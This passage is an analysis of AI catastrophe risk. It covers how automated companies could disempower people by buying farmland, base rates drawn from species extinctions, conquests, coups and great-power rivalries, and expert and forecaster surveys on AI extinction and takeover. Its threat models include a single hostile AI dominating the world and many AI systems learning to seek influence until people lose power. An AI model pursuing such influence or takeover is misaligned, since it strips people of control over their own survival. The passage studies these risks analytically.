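The automated companies in Critch and Russell's story could use up the farmland by buying it lawfully. Suppose a field feeds 20 families, who can pay 40,000 dollars a year for what it grows. An automated company could earn 400,000 dollars a year by covering the field with solar panels, so it offers the farmer far more than the land is worth for growing food. The farmer does nothing wrong by selling, and the first thousand sales hardly affect the price of bread. Eventually, people without jobs can't afford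 to eat, even though entertainment and medical advice cost almost nothing.

Such a rich economy could probably feed everyone easily through welfare payments, charity or dividends, and a government could also forbid the conversion of farmland. Buying land would therefore cause mass starvation only if governments also failed to act for years while their citizens went hungry. This is hard to imagine in a country where voters still matter, but much easier in one where the state gets its money from AI companies and its police are machines, so people would probably lose their political power before they lost their food.

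Whether people would call such a catastrophe violent might depend on who made the decisions. Simon imagines an energy crisis in which rationing kills many people. People would call the rationing a hard choice if a human government decided who got energy, but they might call it an act of war if computers made the same decision, especially if the computers kept enough energy for themselves, as a government would.

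A famine caused by lawful land sales could kill a billion people with no violence beyond a few scuffles. A raid that killed a dozen guards at a chip factory would be more violent than those sales, but far less harmful if it kept people in control of their food supply.

Violence is also a poor guide to who holds power. Bales explains that having power over people need not disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, decides how the players train, but with their consent and for their benefit. But one group can dominate another without ever using its power. If machines fed a population well but could starve it at any time, the people might never experience violence, yet they would have no protection if the machines changed their minds.

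## What historical comparisons, surveys and forecasts show

No transition to superhuman machine intelligence has happened before, so some forecasters start with past events that resemble one. A set of such events is called a reference class, and its base rate is how often they ended in the outcome being forecast. Insurers use this method when they price a new driver's policy from the accident records of other drivers the same age.

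An estimate based on similar past cases depends heavily on which cases count as similar. An insurer could group a driver with other sports car owners or with other people in his village, and each group would give a different price. Insurers have millions of records to show them which grouping predicts best, but nobody can run that check for superhuman AI. Forecasters could group its arrival with past inventions, none of which has wiped out humanity. They could also compare it to the arrival of humans, who were much cleverer than the animals around them, and about half the species of very large animals died out when humans arrived.

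### Base rates for extinction and control

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (about 2023), Zach Freitas-Groff set out base rates for several reference classes, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. For each, he estimated the chance of human extinction, the share of humanity's resources that machines would come to control, or both. The table gives his weighted averages for the first 50 years of superhuman AI.

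| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources machines would control |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 14% (chance that a major invention transforms the world) |
| Consumer products | 2.3% (share with a serious defect) | No estimate |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | No estimate |
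| Governments and companies | No estimate | 20% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His estimates of the machines' share of resources range from 5% to 60%, with averages from 16% to 26%. He concludes that the expected degree of machine control is much greater than the chance of extinction. But that control may include robots that do exactly what their owners want, so the resource figures are not probabilities of disempowerment.

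His estimate for inventions shows how much depends on counting. No invention has ended humanity, but it doesn't follow that the risk is zero. He uses a standard statistical rule, by which *n* threatening inventions without an extinction imply a risk from the next one of

1/(2 + 2*n*)

With ten kinds of threatening invention, the risk is 1/22, or 4.5%. Counting 91 separate inventions instead gives about 0.5%. The record doesn't exclude much higher risks. If each of ten inventions had carried a 37% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving them all. Also, people can only draw up such a list if none of the inventions killed everyone.

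Past technological revolutions do not support predictions of either a war among people or an attack by machines. The Industrial Revolution made later wars far deadlier, but people chose to fight them. The comparison with AI is weakest on the most important point, because steam engines could not make plans or resist their owners.

Freitas-Groff calls his work rough and non-academic, and he relied on his own judgment to choose the inventions and weight the classes. He puts little trust in the extinction figure for existing AI systems, because AI had caused too few deaths to extrapolate from. He also thinks the figure for known threats is probably too low for AI, since AI, unlike an asteroid, could pursue survivors.

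He accepts that two sides can play "reference-class tennis", as they did over religious prophecies, but he thinks some classes are more plausible than others. The exercise also shows which comparison a forecaster must rely on to reach a given answer. People who give more weight to what humans did to other animals should worry more about AI.

### Species that met a cleverer one

Bengio and colleagues note that some writers compare building superhuman agents before anyone can control them to creating a new species with superhuman intellect. In Freitas-Groff's data, 50% of megafauna species, such as mammoths and giant sloths, and 67% of megafauna genera (groups of related species) disappeared after people arrived.

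But he also asks whether humans are the right reference class. The other great apes are intelligent too, and he knows of no extinctions they caused. The loss of megafauna averages about 6% per species across all eight living species of great ape, and 0.1% across some 450 primate species. Carlsmith similarly argues that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

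The human figure seems more relevant to superhuman machines than the averages, because humans, unlike chimpanzees, have a lead over other animals comparable to the one such machines would have over us. But humans are the only species with such a lead, and one case is hardly enough to establish a base rate.

Invasive species are another comparison. Freitas-Groff estimates that each predatory mammal people introduced to an island raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while the estimate for plant-eating mammals is zero. A newcomer's diet seems to matter a great deal, which fits the view that a machine's goals would largely determine what happened to people.

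This comparison suggests that a stronger newcomer tends to cause harm, usually without anything like a war. People killed animals for food and took over their habitats, and a changing climate probably contributed to some of the losses. The comparison breaks down because mammoths didn't design their hunters and couldn't bargain with them or switch them off. People could also survive but live badly. Cattle have multiplied under human control while their wild ancestor died out, but most people wouldn't want to live as cattle do.

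### Conquests by better-armed peoples

Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples as a comparison, including a projection that 90% of minority languages will die out. He left it out because much of that loss comes from absorption into other societies. Leaving it out makes sense for estimating extinction, but conquests may be the most useful comparison for estimating mass death, because the victims were human.

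The European conquest of the Americas probably reached the threshold for an apocalypse. By some common estimates, more than 50 million people died in the century or so after 1492. That was about nine-tenths of the inhabitants and roughly a tenth of humanity, although historians disagree widely about how many people lived there before the conquest. Disease caused most of the deaths, and war, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse. Many thousands of indigenous allies fought alongside the Spanish against the Aztecs.

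Most Indians, by contrast, survived the British conquest of India. The East India Company took over most of the country with armies made up largely of Indian soldiers, and it wanted the population alive to pay taxes. But a famine in Bengal around 1770 killed millions under the Company's rule.

Past conquests suggest that stronger newcomers tend to harm the people already there, through deliberate violence, disease and neglect. The comparison may understate the danger from superhuman machines, because conquerors usually needed labour and taxes, and machines might need neither. On the other hand, unlike conquerors, machines wouldn't bring epidemics by accident and would have to make them or help somebody else do so.

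### Coups and revolutions

Most seizures of power kill few people. The table compares one nearly bloodless coup with some of the most notorious cases of the last century. The death tolls are rough estimates, and historians dispute several of them.

| Case | Deaths | Share of the country's population |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1974 | Fewer than ten | Almost none |
| Chile, 1973–90 | About 3,000 | 0.03% |
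| Indonesia, 1965–66 | 500,000 to 1 million | 0.5–1% |
| Russia, 1917–22 | 7 to 12 million | 5–8% |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.5 to 2 million | 20–25% |

Cambodia is the only case in the table where more than a tenth of the population died, and nearly all of the deaths in that row came after the Khmer Rouge had taken power. In Russia, hunger and disease during the civil war killed more people than the fighting did.

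This reference class points to violence by people, usually on a small scale. It gives little support to Greenblatt's estimate that a machine takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, at least twice the share of Cambodians who died under the Khmer Rouge. Such a forecast has to depend on differences between machines and human usurpers, some of which are large. A dictator needs people to rule, and he needs the same air they do to survive. A coup also affects only one country, so people can flee and neighbours can intervene, as Vietnam did when it overthrew the Khmer Rouge.

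### Rising and ruling powers

The political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. In his 2017 book *Destined for War*, he counts 12 that ended in war, and he warns that the United States and China could also go to war.

Allison's 12 wars in 16 cases give a base rate of 75%. Critics object to how he chose the cases. Historians tend to remember a rivalry because it led to a war, so a list of famous rivalries will probably leave out rising powers that nobody fought. If Allison missed 16 peaceful cases, the rate would be 12 in 32, or 38%. Some of the wars also fit his pattern badly. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, Japan's economy was far smaller and in no position to overtake the American one.

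The period also matters, because neither of the two cases since 1945 on Allison's list led to a war between the powers involved. These are the rivalry between the Soviet Union and the United States, where nuclear weapons probably helped prevent war, and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe.

Allison's cases clearly support the prediction of violence by people, and they fit the theories of preventive attack, but they are weaker evidence for an apocalypse. The deadliest war on the list, the Second World War, killed about 2% to 4% of the world's population. A nuclear war could be far worse, but no case on the list shows how likely one is. AI could also shift power within months, whereas most of the powers he studied rose over decades.

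### What researchers and the public expect

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

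The surveyors also asked how good or bad the long-run results would be if AI outperformed people at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the share giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across questions.

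AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that 97% of respondents answered one type of question that mentioned extinction and 95% answered the other, in response to suspicions that only a handful of researchers had done so. The surveyors randomly assigned each person only some of the wordings.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Rendall and colleagues report that researchers in 2023 gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

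Survey results depend on who answers at least as much as on when they answer. Before the discussion began at a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who fear extinction are more likely to attend such an event. Surveys of the public have the same problem when respondents choose whether to take part, as readers probably did in a 2025 *Live Science* poll in which 46% wanted AI development halted because of existential risks.

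The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer answers from experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. All of them belong to the LEAP panel, which the institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year project. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The table gives the experts' median answers.

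| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Progress in 2026 has been closer to the rapid scenario in mathematics and software, but not in physical work.

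In their written comments, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by giving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

The median member of the public saw a 35% chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. The public's lower estimate is some evidence against the idea that films lead ordinary people to exaggerate the danger.

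### Would people or machines cause the deaths?

Most of these questions don't specify how AI would cause the outcome. If two countries destroyed each other in a war over AI, respondents in 2023 could reasonably have disagreed about whether that counted as extinction caused by AI.

The clearest attempt to separate the causes is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from August 2020. Its 75 respondents, all researchers in AI safety or governance, assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and then divided the probability among six explanations:

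- One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many AI systems learn in training to seek influence, and people die out or lose all influence.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence.
- People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without advances in AI.
- People deliberately misuse AI in some other way.
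- Something else happens.

The median answers for the five specific explanations were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. War and misuse by people therefore each looked about as likely as any single takeover scenario. But the median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios 50% in total, so these researchers worried more about AI takeover than about war or misuse.

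The respondents also disagreed sharply. For every explanation, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey's definition of an existential catastrophe due to AI was also a problem, because it could include a nuclear war that a helpful AI, built in time, might have prevented. And a permanent loss of influence need not kill anyone, so the answers don't show who would cause the most deaths.

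In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about AI misuse and misaligned AI separately. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts estimated a 21% chance that people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and about a 17% chance that misaligned AI would. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 12% and 9%.

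The gap between the estimates for people and machines is too small to support much of a conclusion, since the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to about 28%. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so different people answered the two questions. More importantly, a loss of more than 100 billion dollars counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and cybercrime could cause such a loss. Saeri and colleagues note that no historical record exists to calibrate estimates for misalignment.

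In *Ragnarök Question Series*, a user of the forecasting site Metaculus called Tamay asked how likely it was that an AI failure would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. The median answer from 368 forecasters was 35%. A war fought with obedient AI would presumably not count as an AI failure, so forecasters would have grouped it with causes unrelated to AI, such as an asteroid.

The LEAP panel considered causes only for the smaller disaster. Its members most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems that use AI. They less often expected transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. These answers don't tell us much about larger disasters, because a faulty power grid could hardly kill 800 million people, though it could easily kill 50.

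None of these surveys includes the two questions that would settle what experts think: how likely people are to kill a tenth of humanity using AI or fighting over it, and how likely machines are to do so against everyone's wishes.

### Experts against skilled forecasters

Specialists know more about AI, but they may have entered the field because they were already worried about it. Superforecasters have better forecasting records but usually know less about the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from both groups for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to combine their strengths and converge on good predictions, but they did not converge.

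In their final forecasts, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Part of the gap may come from who took part, since about 42% of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

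A later exercise with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed about AI, also failed to bring them to agreement. After months of argument, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A more than hundredfold difference between well-informed people suggests that neither figure deserves much confidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions, covering several subjects, that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The median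 superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The superforecasters could still be right about extinction, because AI could improve quickly and do little harm. But LEAP's experts put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Anyone who gave a low estimate in 2022 because they expected AI to improve slowly now has a good reason to raise it.
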